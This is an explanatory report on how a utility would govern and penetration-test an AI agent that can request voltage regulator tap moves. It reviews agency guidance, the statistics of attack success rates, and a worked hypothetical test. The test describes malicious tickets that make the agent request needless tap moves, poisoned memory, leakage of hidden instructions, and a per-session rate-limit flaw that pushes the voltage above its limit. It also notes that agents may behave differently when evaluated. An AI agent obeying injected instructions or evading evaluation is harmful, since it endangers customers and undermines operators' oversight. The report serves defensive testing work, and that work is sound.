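CISA and ASD's ACSC led the two joint guides most directly relevant to the example utility. The December 2025 principles are for owners and operators of critical infrastructure and cover AI in OT, including simple predictive models. CISA and its partners state that the principles are entirely voluntary and override no existing legal duty.

The May 2026 guidance on agents has a wider audience of government, critical infrastructure and industry. It mainly covers language-model agents and their introduction into office IT. ASD's ACSC and its partners give separate advice to developers, vendors and operators, and suggest that buyers also read the developers' advice when choosing a product. All six agencies behind this guidance had also signed the OT principles.

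Neither guide fully covers the example agent, which runs on an office server but can request changes to equipment on a feeder. The utility would have to read the two guides together.

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has a more formal document, EN 304 223, which sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. In December 2025, CISA and its partners were still referring operators to an earlier technical specification with the same title. By May, ASD's ACSC listed the full European Standard, a type of document that national standards bodies vote on. EN 304 223 applies to AI in general and is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. It is separate from the standard that CEN and CENELEC are preparing for the AI Act, so following it does not create a presumption of compliance with the act.

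*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), the first of two relevant NIST projects, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. That framework lists the results a security programme should achieve, from assigning responsibility to recovering after an incident. The profile adds advice on securing an organisation's own AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. It also gives each result a proposed priority from 1 to 3 (Mondaq, *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*). The profile's examples include power grids that use AI to balance loads (Inside Privacy, *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*).

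NIST published the profile as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January. It planned a fuller public draft for 2026 but does not appear to have released one yet. A law firm's commentary, Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could come to treat the non-binding profile as a benchmark for reasonable care. That is plausible for a final version. For now, a utility can use the draft as a checklist, but it would be unwise to write the priority numbers into a long-term contract.

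The second project adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Most US federal systems must follow the catalogue, including those of federal power agencies such as the Bonneville Power Administration. Other organisations can choose to follow it. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a version of the catalogue for a particular situation, with selected controls, adjusted settings and extra guidance.

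In a January 2026 outline, NIST (2026) proposed five volumes, the last to cover single agents and groups of agents. It aimed to publish drafts of the first two by the end of June and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. On 20 October the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed nothing newer than the January outline, so the work is probably behind schedule.

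The agent volume may also fit a utility poorly when it is published. Digital Health Insights describes the single-agent cases as office assistants and coding tools. In its outline, NIST assumes systems of "moderate" impact, whose failure would cause serious but not catastrophic harm. Some grid control systems belong in the next category up.

The planned volume on predictive AI has two cases, one of which is closer to a utility's work. In that case, a model reads sensor data, predicts equipment failures and automates work orders. The example agent does much the same, but it also reads email and tickets from strangers.

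OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, lists risks of AI agents in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. The list is for people who build and defend agents, and it has no legal force. Its entries include hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory. ASD's ACSC warns that older threat lists, including OWASP's list for language-model applications, focus on weaknesses of the model and may miss attacks that only work on agents. The agentic list helps to cover those attacks.

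| Document | Issuer | Addressed to | Legal force | Status in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles for AI in OT | CISA and eight other agencies | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure | Voluntary | Published December 2025 |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | ASD's ACSC and five other agencies | Government, critical infrastructure, industry | Voluntary | Published May 2026 |
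| EN 304 223 | ETSI | Developers and operators of AI systems | Voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it | Published |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | NIST | Any organisation that uses AI | Voluntary | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| SP 800-53 overlay for agents (IR 8605D) | NIST | Organisations that use the SP 800-53 catalogue | Guidelines | Planned, no draft listed |
| *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* | OWASP | People who build and defend agents | None | Published |

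### Where the agencies would allow agents

The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, keeping language models out of safety decisions, and minimizing active control of OT without a person in the loop. These limits are harder to apply than they look because the agencies leave much of the interpretation to the operator.

The guidance does not define "low-risk". ASD's ACSC and its partners ask organisations to classify each of an agent's actions by its potential impact, its likelihood and how easily someone could reverse it. A single tap move appears low-risk by these criteria because it changes the voltage only slightly and an operator can undo it in moments. But eight moves in the same direction take a feeder from nominal voltage to its upper limit. A utility that assesses one move at a time could call the task low-risk in good faith, so it should assess the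 worst sequence of moves that the gateway would permit.

"Non-sensitive" is also a stricter limit than it sounds. CISA and its partners say operators should protect voltage readings because they can reveal how a system behaves. If a supplier trains a model on these readings, the model may retain some of the information long after the readings would have lost their value. Even without the tap permission, the example agent reads years of sensor history, so the utility would have to decide whether that task is non-sensitive.

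The agencies worry about active control mainly because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. An AI system may also be too slow for equipment with strict timing requirements. Where AI does change control settings, CISA and its partners suggest that safety thresholds or a second sensor trigger human intervention. The utility could, for instance, have its gateway stop and call an operator whenever two voltage sensors on a feeder disagree by more than 1%. This would catch a tampered sensor that reads 3% too low, which the gateway's existing rules would miss.

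The advice to "limit" active control is not a ban, and the utility could argue that its cap of two steps per 15 minutes is such a limit. This argument is harder to make under the guidance on agents. ASD's ACSC and its partners want a person to approve any high-impact action in advance, and the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. The utility would therefore have to show that the permitted sequences of tap moves are not high-impact, which is difficult because the moves may be based on false readings.

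The agencies recommend widening an agent's permissions in stages and withdrawing them after failures. The example agent might spend six months drafting work orders, then recommend tap moves to an operator, and only later send requests for one feeder.

Both guides also advise organisations to consider whether they need AI for the task at all. The example utility might not, since voltage regulators normally come with a simple automatic controller that keeps the voltage within a band. The agent would have to do something useful that this controller cannot, such as taking account of a repair mentioned in an outage ticket.

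### Agents in mission-critical work

The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks, but they begin their guidance by observing that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they "support mission-critical capabilities". The advice does not strictly contradict this description of current practice, but if agents are already doing critical work, many organisations may have gone beyond the advice before the agencies gave it.

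A more reassuring explanation is that an agent can support a critical service by doing a fairly safe task, as Duke Energy's agents do when they prepare data for interconnection studies. The agencies give no examples or numbers, and most publicly known cases at utilities involve tasks like this.

However, the agencies also describe safeguards for high-stakes actions, including approval by several agents and then by a person. These would be unnecessary if agents only did low-risk work, so the agencies probably expect some organisations to ignore the limit and want them to use safeguards when they do. This is sensible, but it weakens the limit, because a utility that wants to automate tap moves can treat the safeguards as implied permission.

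The restriction also appears to be temporary. The agencies advise organisations to assume, until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, that agents may behave unexpectedly. They don't say how to tell when these are mature enough, so each utility will have to decide, probably under pressure from vendors who think they already are.

### Whether agents need standards of their own

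ASD's ACSC and its partners want organisations to manage the security of agents within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, not as a separate discipline. They reason that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems because they run on ordinary hardware and software, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats. Stealing the example agent's key is a familiar kind of attack, and the utility already has rules for protecting and replacing keys.

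NIST similarly argues for reusing its control catalogue, saying that it gives everyone a common technical foundation and that NIST's general process for managing security risk works for any type of system without modification. The January outline provides some evidence for this. In a sample table of 11 controls for predictive AI, NIST planned to add explanation to all 11 and specify a setting for one, but not to change the underlying requirement of any. The sample is small and does not cover agents, which are the harder case.

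A separate set of rules would also have practical drawbacks. If one committee at the utility reviews AI and another reviews OT security, each may assume the other has examined the tap permission. New standards take years to write, as the delay to the EU's high-risk AI duties showed, and agents change faster than most technologies.

The agencies' own findings support the case for separate standards. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe the relevant standards as immature and note that governance designed for people does not always work for agents. CISA and its partners found AI standards poorly suited to OT. The existing frameworks to which the agencies refer operators may therefore contain little about an agent that can change the voltage on a feeder.

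Some existing controls also rely on assumptions about software that are not true of agents. One control that NIST proposes for its predictive AI volume restricts input to trusted sources and approved formats. This works well for a model that receives temperature readings from known sensors, but the example agent has to accept free-text outage tickets from any customer. The utility could formally adopt the control, but applying it to the tickets would make the agent useless.

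Testing is a larger problem. Ordinary software that passes a test will normally pass it again, but ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. Results can also change with small differences in wording and between scenarios. The agencies conclude that these gaps can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". Requiring a utility to test its systems is of little help if it is unclear what a pass shows about an agent's security.

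After a workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST reached a similar conclusion about incident response. It reported that the usual procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, partly because a technically secure system can still cause harm through a wrong output or an unsafe decision. NIST plans to revise its main incident response guide and write further guidance on agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that NIST and two other agencies published voluntary practices in October for incidents that arise while developers train or evaluate agents.

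The two sides partly agree. The agencies that favour existing frameworks also call for evaluations designed for agents, and NIST is adding agent-specific material to its existing documents. The stronger argument for existing frameworks is that the utility can limit the damage an agent could do without waiting for a new standard. A policy gateway is a form of access control, so the utility can already require one, and it can remove permissions the agent does not need.

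The argument for new standards is stronger for evidence, because neither joint guide gives a pass mark, such as how many malicious tickets an agent must resist, across how many attempts, before it may request a tap move. Such a test requirement could go into an existing standard such as IEC 62443, where OT engineers and their suppliers would already look. Until someone writes one, a utility has to choose the figures itself and put them in its contract with the agent's supplier.

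## What a penetration test of an agent can and cannot show

A utility has to decide which kind of test a pass mark applies to before it can put the mark in its contract with the agent's supplier. Security firms and AI companies offer at least five kinds, sometimes under the same name, and each tests something different about the agent.

### Five kinds of test

In a vulnerability scan, a program checks machines against a list of known flaws, usually without exploiting them. In a penetration test, specialists try to exploit the flaws they find. In a red-team exercise, attackers use realistic means to pursue a goal, such as causing an outage. The defenders, most of whom don't know about the exercise, try to detect and stop them.

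A robustness benchmark, a method from AI research, runs a fixed set of attacks against a model or agent and counts the successes. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, whether or not anyone attacks it.

| Kind of test | Question about the example agent |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Does the agent's server run software with a known flaw? |
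| Penetration test | Can someone who can only send tickets and email make the agent request a needless tap move? |
| Red-team exercise | Can an attacker push a feeder's voltage to its limit before the control room notices? |
| Robustness benchmark | What share of 500 prepared malicious messages does the agent obey? |
| Capability evaluation | Could the agent's model work out a sequence of permitted tap moves that does the most damage? |

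An agent could easily do well in one test and badly in another. For example, a fully updated server would pass a vulnerability scan, but the agent running on it might still follow instructions in a malicious ticket. A more capable model may be better at recognising such a ticket, but may also do more harm if an attacker misleads it.

The names of these tests often cause confusion. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI red teaming" for almost any attempt to provoke bad behaviour from an AI system, including what the table calls a robustness benchmark. If a supplier reports that its agent "passed red teaming", the utility should therefore ask whether anyone tested detection and response. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend red teaming for agents, along with testing in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) before deployment. A sandbox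 is the right place to test whether the agent obeys a hostile email, but it normally has no control room staff, so it can't show whether they would notice the result.

### Why a pass means less for an agent

The policy gateway's rules are fixed, so a tester can check each one at its limits and be fairly confident in the result. But the agent may ignore a malicious ticket on Monday and follow the same ticket on Tuesday. Some of this variation comes from the model's randomness. ASD's ACSC also points to changes in the rest of the model's context and in the inputs from its environment. For example, by Tuesday the agent's memory might contain a note about low-voltage complaints on that feeder, which would make the attacker's request look reasonable.

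An attack's success can also depend on its wording. An average success rate of 1% could mean that each of 100 malicious tickets works one time in 100, or that one ticket always works and the other 99 never do. In the second case, an attacker who finds the working ticket can use it every time. The problem is also harder to fix, because a filter that blocks one sentence may let through a paraphrase.

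A test result also applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. The supplier may replace the model with one that writes better work orders but is easier to mislead. Changing the agent's instructions, tools or memory can also make it easier to mislead.

None of this weakens a successful attack as evidence. If testers make the agent raise a feeder's voltage and can repeat it, the weakness exists, however many other attempts failed. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red teaming as a kind of "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism of success rates. A penetration test is therefore much better at finding a weakness than at showing that there is none.

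### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each malicious ticket has the same probability *p* of making the agent request a tap move, independently of the others. The probability that all *k* tickets fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
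| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99% |

An attacker who can open 100 tickets would probably get past an agent that resists 99% of attacks. The utility can reduce this risk by limiting how many tickets each customer may open, although a determined attacker could use several accounts.

The same arithmetic makes many published success rates impossible to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its own rules. The study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. But the new method had 392 chances per question and needed only one success, while the older method was judged on a single response. With 392 chances, even an attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also put 160 supposedly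 forbidden questions to an older chatbot, Llama 2, 50 times each at a high randomness setting. Without any jailbreak, they got at least one response that counted as a success for 83% of the questions.

Errors in judging what counts as a success can also distort the rate. The judge is often another AI model, which may misjudge some systems more than others. In one worked example, two systems that each fail half the time appear to fail 46% and 60% of the time. For tap moves, the utility can avoid this problem by checking the gateway's log to see whether the agent sent a request. Work orders are harder, because someone has to decide whether the agent left out an important warning.

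### How much a clean result proves

If 300 independent attempts all fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate for such attacks is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, all 300 attempts would fail only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). The rule of three approximates this bound for other sample sizes: after *n* failed attempts and no successes, the 95% upper bound is about 3/*n*.

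Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this rule to work out which safety claims a test can support. The exact minimum is 299 attempts for the 1% bound, nearly 3,000 for 0.1%, and nearly 30,000 for 0.01%. Kaur works at a security company's research lab and the paper is a preprint, but the mathematics is elementary and dates from 1983.

For the utility, a bound of 1% is not very reassuring, because an attacker who succeeds on 1% of tickets has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tickets. To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate per ticket would have to be about 0.05%. Showing that would take about 5,800 test attempts with no successful attack.

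Those attempts also have to be independent, and test tickets rarely are. A tester might write 30 basic tickets and produce ten versions of each. If the agent resists one version, it will probably resist the others too, so the 300 tickets provide less evidence than 300 independent ones would. The usual correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions per ticket and *ρ* measures how similar their results are. With ten versions and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the 300 attempts are equivalent to roughly 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.9%.

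Even a very large sample of attacks only supports conclusions about similar attacks. An agent that resists three hundred attacks in English-language tickets may still follow an instruction hidden in a vendor's attachment. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real chatbot queries. The prompts within a collection resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so this does not prove that the collections miss real attacks. No large public record of real attacks seems to exist, and a tester who cannot compare the test with real attacks has to argue that the two are similar.

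Testers who report a clean test should therefore state exactly what they counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early chatbot model, which listed four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report did not give the number of harmful responses, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response. NIST has similarly complained that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured. The utility's contract could avoid this problem by defining an attempt as one new ticket, processed once by a freshly reset copy of the agent.

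### Attackers who adapt and agents that notice

A fixed set of 300 tickets simulates an attacker who does not adapt. A real attacker can see how the agent responds, for example by reading its reply to a ticket, and adjust the next attempt. The attempts are then not independent, and the chance of success may rise with each one.

Automated attacks already work this way. *SIR* (2026) compares a new method that adapts to an agent's previous response with another adaptive method, allowing each ten attempts at a task. On the tasks where each method eventually succeeded, the new one needed about half as many attempts, a difference that a final success rate would not show. *SIRAJ* (2025) reports that its automated attacker's success rate kept rising with more rounds, even though its developers had trained it on only three. A test that stops after three rounds may therefore greatly underestimate what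 an attacker could do in a month.

Kaur argues that it is a serious mistake to count every message from a skilled tester as a separate attempt. If a tester sends 100 messages and bases each on the response to the last, together they make up one trial. By this count, a two-week penetration test that finds nothing is also a single trial. For a second independent trial, another tester would have to start again without the first tester's notes.

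One such trial can still be strong evidence if the testers are good. The utility could check this by giving them a deliberately weakened copy of the agent as well as the real one. Suppose the team would break into a weak agent 90% of the time and a sound agent 10% of the time. If the utility initially thought the agent equally likely to be weak or sound, one campaign without a break-in would reduce the probability that it is weak from 50% to 10%. If another team breaks into weak agents 90% of the time and sound ones 85% of the time, the same result would reduce the probability only to 40%, because that team breaks into both kinds almost equally often. These percentages are illustrative, and measuring the real ones would take many campaigns. But if a team cannot break into even the weakened copy, its failure to break into the real agent is little evidence that the agent is sound.

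ASD's ACSC also warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. A sandbox can contain many clues that it is a test, such as customers with invented names or a historian with only a week of data. If these clues make the agent more careful, all 300 attempts may fail for the same reason, which will be absent in service, so a larger sample would not help.

Testers can make the sandbox more realistic by copying in a month of real tickets and sensor data, hiding the malicious tickets among the real ones, and connecting the agent to a simulated regulator. They can also check whether the agent handles routine tickets the same way in the sandbox as in service. A match would be somewhat reassuring, but it would not rule out the possibility that the model recognises only the attacks as tests.

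### Which rules require testing

NERC's CIP-010 standard sets the clearest timetable for the North American grid. Utilities must assess the vulnerabilities of high- and medium-impact systems at least once every 15 calendar months, either on paper or with an active test. High-impact systems also need an active assessment at least once every 36 calendar months, where the system allows it. *Initial Performance of Recurring CIP Standard Requirements*, a list from the regional reliability body MRO, gives these intervals for the current version, and NERC's *CIP-010-5*, which takes effect in 2028, keeps them. Utilities must also record a plan, with dates, to fix what they find.

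Neither assessment has to be a penetration test. Under the guidance in NERC's *CIP-010-3*, a superseded version, an active assessment should include finding the devices on the network, identifying open ports and services, scanning for known vulnerabilities and looking for wireless signals. The list does not include exploiting a weakness or sending hostile text to a model. A utility could probably comply fully without learning whether its agent obeys malicious tickets. The example agent's server most likely falls outside the standard anyway.

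Part 4-1 of IEC 62443, which covers how suppliers develop control-system products, comes closer to requiring a simulated attack. It includes penetration testing and requirements for the testers' independence, and it links testing to the development process rather than to a fixed interval.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has the most demanding tests, but it applies to banks, exchanges and other financial firms, not to utilities. Article 26 requires firms that the authorities select to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years, unless their authority changes the interval. This is closer to a red-team exercise than to an ordinary penetration test. Testers use intelligence about real attackers and work on live systems, and the active attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks.

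Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attack but sets no testing interval. Article 9 requires providers to test these systems before selling them or putting them into service, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance. A maximum attack success rate could be such a threshold, but the provider has to choose the number. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to test their products' security regularly but does not specify how often.

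| Rule | Who tests | Required test | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP-010 | Utilities with high- or medium-impact systems | Vulnerability assessment, on paper or active | Every 15 months, plus an active one every 36 months for high-impact systems |
| IEC 62443-4-1 | Suppliers that adopt it | Security tests, including penetration tests | During development, with no fixed interval |
| DORA, Article 26 | Selected EU financial firms | Threat-led test on live systems | Usually at least every three years |
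| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Tests against thresholds chosen in advance | Before sale or use, with no fixed interval afterwards |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of connected products | Security tests and reviews | "Regular" |

### Whether to retest after every change

If the agent's supplier updates the model every month, a utility that tests every 15 months could use 14 further versions before the next test, and one that tests every 36 months could use 35. The model would change two or three times during a single DORA-style exercise. A fixed test schedule that suits unchanging equipment is therefore a poor basis for trusting an agent that is updated this often.

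The grid standards already require some testing when systems change. Under CIP-010-5, a utility must authorise any change that alters how certain technical security controls behave, such as network access, malware protection or login checks, and verify that the change has not damaged them. For high-impact systems, it must test the change before it goes live. But a new model could leave all these controls intact and still be easier to mislead with an email, so replacing the model might not trigger these requirements. It would be fairly natural to extend them to cover the agent's own resistance to attack.

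If resetting the sandbox, submitting a ticket and checking the log take two minutes per attempt, a scripted retest could run 300 attempts in ten hours without anyone present. Human testing would take much longer. Two specialists working for two weeks on each monthly update would spend a combined 240 working days a year, slightly more than one full-time job. These figures are assumed, but human testing would still take most of the time even if they were wrong by half.

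Retesting also produces false alarms. Suppose the utility rejects any version that fails once in 300 attempts. It would reject a good agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% about 26% of the time, or about three times a year. Each rejection would delay an update that might fix a security flaw. The utility could instead run 473 attempts and allow one failure, which supports the same 1% bound and reduces the chance of rejecting the good agent to about 8%. Someone should still investigate the ticket that caused the failure, because an attacker might be able to reuse it.

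A small retest cannot show whether an update has made the agent slightly better or worse. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,700 attempts on each version, or about five days per version at two minutes an attempt. The supplier might also train the model to resist the particular tickets in the test, so the utility should keep some of them secret and replace them regularly.

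A reasonable compromise is to run the scripted test on every new version of the agent and keep the tap permission switched off until that version passes. The utility would hire human testers once a year and whenever the agent gains a tool or a permission. The gateway needs retesting only when its own rules, software or settings change. This puts most of the effort into testing the agent, where the uncertainty is, and limits the harm if the agent's test misses something.

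The plan depends on the utility knowing when the model changes. Its contract should require notice of updates and, if possible, let it stay on a fixed version until the new one passes. ASD's ACSC also recommends continuous evaluation. For instance, the utility could send 20 test tickets a day to a sandbox copy that uses the same hosted model. If an unannounced update raised the success rate to 20%, there would be a 99% chance of at least one success on the first day, which would reveal the change. If the rate rose from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of a success that day would be only 18%.

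## How a penetration test of an infrastructure agent is carried out

Before the example utility lets its agent request tap moves on live feeders, it hires a network penetration tester, a language model specialist and a control engineer to test the agent. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) supports this kind of mixed team, arguing that testing only the AI components, or only the ordinary software around them, does not properly imitate an attacker.

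The team can follow a published method. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), released on 20 October, divides a test into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the attack surface, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) is specific to agents. According to OODA Loop's *Agentic AI Red Teaming*, it covers 12 threat categories, including hijacked authorisation and corrupted memory, and gives step-by-step procedures and logging advice for each. Both guides are general, so the control engineer has to add anything specific to voltage and equipment.

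### Authority, scope and stop conditions

Attacking a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, even if the attacker means well. The test therefore begins with written authorisation from someone entitled to give it. The utility can authorise attacks on its own systems, but not on those of the vendors that email it or the cloud provider that hosts its language model. The testers may attack those companies' systems only with their written consent.

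*Red Teaming for Program Managers* lists four matters to settle in advance: why the organisation needs the assessment, what the team must deliver, who performs it and how the organisation will use the results. The utility needs the assessment to decide whether to switch on the tap permission. The team must deliver findings that the utility's engineers can reproduce, and the utility agrees to keep the permission off while any serious finding is unresolved.

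Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) summarises OWASP's advice to buyers of AI red teaming services, which treats stock collections of jailbreaks and claims of complete coverage as warning signs. A firm that examines only the model's text, and not its tool calls, would miss the tap requests.

The scope covers a replica of the agent, its gateway and one voltage regulator, but no live feeder. The testers start from two positions. In the first, they can only send tickets and email, like any member of the public. In the second, called an "assumed breach", they already hold the agent's key, so they don't spend most of the test stealing a password. CISA's red team switched to an assumed breach during an engagement that Security Magazine describes, and the defenders still caught and contained some of the team's later activity.

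The authorisation also lists events that stop the test at once:

- The replica contacts an address outside the agreed list.
- One of its work orders appears in the real dispatch system.
- The test regulator moves when nobody has sent a command.
- A storm arrives and the control room needs its engineers back.

The network conditions should trigger an automatic shutdown. Participants at NIST's workshop on AI incidents warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, MeriTalk reported. If one of the other conditions is met, a named person at the utility can halt the test by telephone.

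### A map of inputs and tools

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a free guide to testing methods, advises testers to list every agent, tool, data source and outside input before attacking anything. The guide's example agent has six kinds of input.

| Input | Who can influence it | What it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Outage tickets | Any customer, call-centre staff | Work orders, tap requests |
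| Vendor email and attachments | Anyone who knows the address | Work orders, tap requests |
| Sensor history | Anyone who can alter a sensor or the historian | Tap requests, overheating warnings |
| Memory | Anyone whose text the agent has read | Every later session |
| Tool results and descriptions | The tools' suppliers | Which tool the agent uses, and how |
| Instructions and settings | The utility's administrators, the agent's supplier | Everything the agent does |

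The testers then compare the tools the supplier documented with what the agent's account can do. In this test they find that the mailbox tool can send email as well as read it. The agent never needs to send email, and an attacker could use the feature to steal network diagrams, so the utility removes it before the test continues.

The next step is threat modelling, in which the team works out who might attack, what they would want and how they could get it. CISA and its partners recommend that security teams use two catalogues together, both by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. ATT&CK lists techniques that intruders use against ordinary computers, and ATLAS lists techniques against AI systems. In the example, ATT&CK covers the theft of the agent's key and ATLAS covers the malicious ticket.

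Testers can use OWASP's lists to check for gaps. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the list for language-model applications treats the model as one component of a program, while the agentic list applies once the model has tools and memory and its actions have consequences. The example agent needs both lists, because leaving a warning out of a summary falls under "misinformation" in the first and moving a tap needlessly falls under misused tools in the second.

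These catalogues don't cover what is dangerous on a feeder, so the control engineer writes the attack goals: push a feeder's voltage above 1.05 per unit, hide an overheating transformer, or send a repair crew to the wrong substation. The testers try to achieve each goal through every input that could plausibly lead to it.

### Why the testers use a replica

A network scanner finds devices by sending them unusual traffic and recording which ones respond. An office computer can usually handle this, but an old controller may have little memory and very simple network software, so the same traffic can make it freeze or restart. NIST's guide to OT security, SP 800-82, warns that scanning can disrupt controllers. A successful test could also cause harm, because proving on a live feeder that a ticket can raise the voltage means raising it in people's homes.

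CISA and its partners instead recommend moving from simple simulations to realistic test systems and only then to production. The agencies favour simple simulations at the start because testers can repeat them quickly. In the example, a short program stands in for the voltage regulator and adds 0.625% to the voltage after each step up. The testers can reset it in seconds and try hundreds of tickets.

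The next stage is hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which real equipment runs against a simulation of the system around it. The utility sets up a spare regulator and its controller in a workshop. A computer calculates what the feeder's voltage would be after each tap move and passes the result to a real voltage sensor's communication unit, which reports it to the gateway. The test therefore includes the real delays of the controller and the sensor link, but no customer is connected.

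The replica has to match the working system closely. OWASP AI Exchange recommends using the same model version, instructions, tools, permissions and settings as in production. Test messages should also arrive by the normal route. If a tester pastes text straight into the model, the result will not show whether the ticket system's filter would have stopped that text.

Realistic data is harder to arrange. CISA and its partners advise against exposing production data in test systems, so the utility should remove customers' names, addresses and account numbers from the tickets it copies. Too much editing could make the tickets look artificial, which might help the model recognise a test. Replacing each real name with a plausible invented one is probably the best compromise.

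Even a good replica differs from a live feeder in ways that may affect the test results. Rooftop solar panels and capacitor banks also affect voltage, and a simulation may represent them badly or leave them out. A regulator installed 15 years ago may run older software than the spare in the workshop, and its radio link may drop messages in bad weather. The testers should list these differences in their report, because the OWASP AI Exchange treats gaps in coverage as findings.

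### Attempts through each input

The team first checks that the controls work when nobody is attacking. It sends the gateway one ordinary request, which the gateway should allow, and one request for three steps, which it should reject. Without this check, a tester who later gets past a control cannot tell whether the attack defeated the control or the control never worked.

The testers then try each input separately. Some attacks use a single message, while others are spread over several messages that each seem harmless. OWASP AI Exchange advises running both, since an agent that resists a single message may fail in a longer exchange. To test the memory, a tester plants a false note, starts a new session and checks whether the note still affects the agent's work. To test the sensor history, the control engineer supplies readings that are wrong but physically possible.

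The testers count successes from the gateway's log, so they also check that the agent cannot delete or alter it.

Testers run each attempt several times because the agent's behaviour varies. In the invented results, the agent resists most of the malicious tickets in every run. But in 24 of 40 runs, one ticket written to resemble a note from a field crew causes the agent to request two steps up needlessly.

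### Attempts to widen permissions

The attack has achieved little so far, because two steps raise the voltage by only 1.25%. The testers next look for ways to make the agent do more than the utility intended. One common route, mentioned in OWASP's advice to buyers, is to get an agent with ordinary privileges to call an administrator's tool. Others include altering values in a request and using keys left in a readable file.

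OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing such limits without the model, by sending requests directly to the program that enforces them. This is faster than waiting for the agent to make a mistake that tests the limits, and the results are much easier to interpret. Using the agent's key, the network tester asks the gateway for three steps at once, for a regulator not on its list, and for a negative number of steps, and the gateway refuses each request.

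The gateway's rate limit has a flaw, however, because it counts steps separately for each session and the agent opens a new session for every ticket. Each ticket gets its own allowance of two steps per 15 minutes. Four tickets can therefore produce eight steps within a minute, raising the simulated feeder from its nominal voltage to 1.05 per unit. The utility had assumed this would take 45 minutes. At 1.05, the gateway blocks any further increase, as it should.

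A test of the model or a quick review of the gateway's rules could have missed this problem, which appears only when several tickets arrive together. The rule allows two steps per 15 minutes, and the gateway enforces it exactly as programmed. *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, a summary of the Cloud Security Alliance's method, also stresses testing the full chain of actions and not just the model's output.

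### The physical effect

The testers repeat the attack on the replica with the real regulator, and the result is worse. The voltage sensor reports to the gateway only once a minute, whereas the simple simulation updated the voltage instantly. Six tickets arrive just after a report, so the gateway compares each request with the same old reading of 1.00 and approves all 12 steps. At four seconds per step, the regulator finishes in 48 seconds, before the next report. The voltage is then 1.075 (12 × 0.625% = 7.5%), well above the limit.

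A few seconds later, the gateway also rejects the agent's requests to bring the voltage back down. It permits a move only if the voltage will be inside the band afterwards, and one or two steps down from 1.075 would still leave it outside. An operator has to lower it by hand.

The control engineer now estimates the consequences. A short period at 1.075 would probably pass unnoticed in most homes, but several hours could shorten the life of some appliances and might trip sensitive equipment, such as a clinic's scanner. The effect would probably be worse at night, when demand is low.

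### Scoring and a sample finding

Ranking findings by how often the attack works would give poor priorities. In the same test, the agent reveals part of its hidden instructions in 36 of 40 runs. OWASP tells developers to assume that outsiders may discover such text and to keep passwords and other secrets out of it, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The example utility has followed this advice, so the leak does little harm and gets a low score, while the voltage attack gets a high score even though it works less often.

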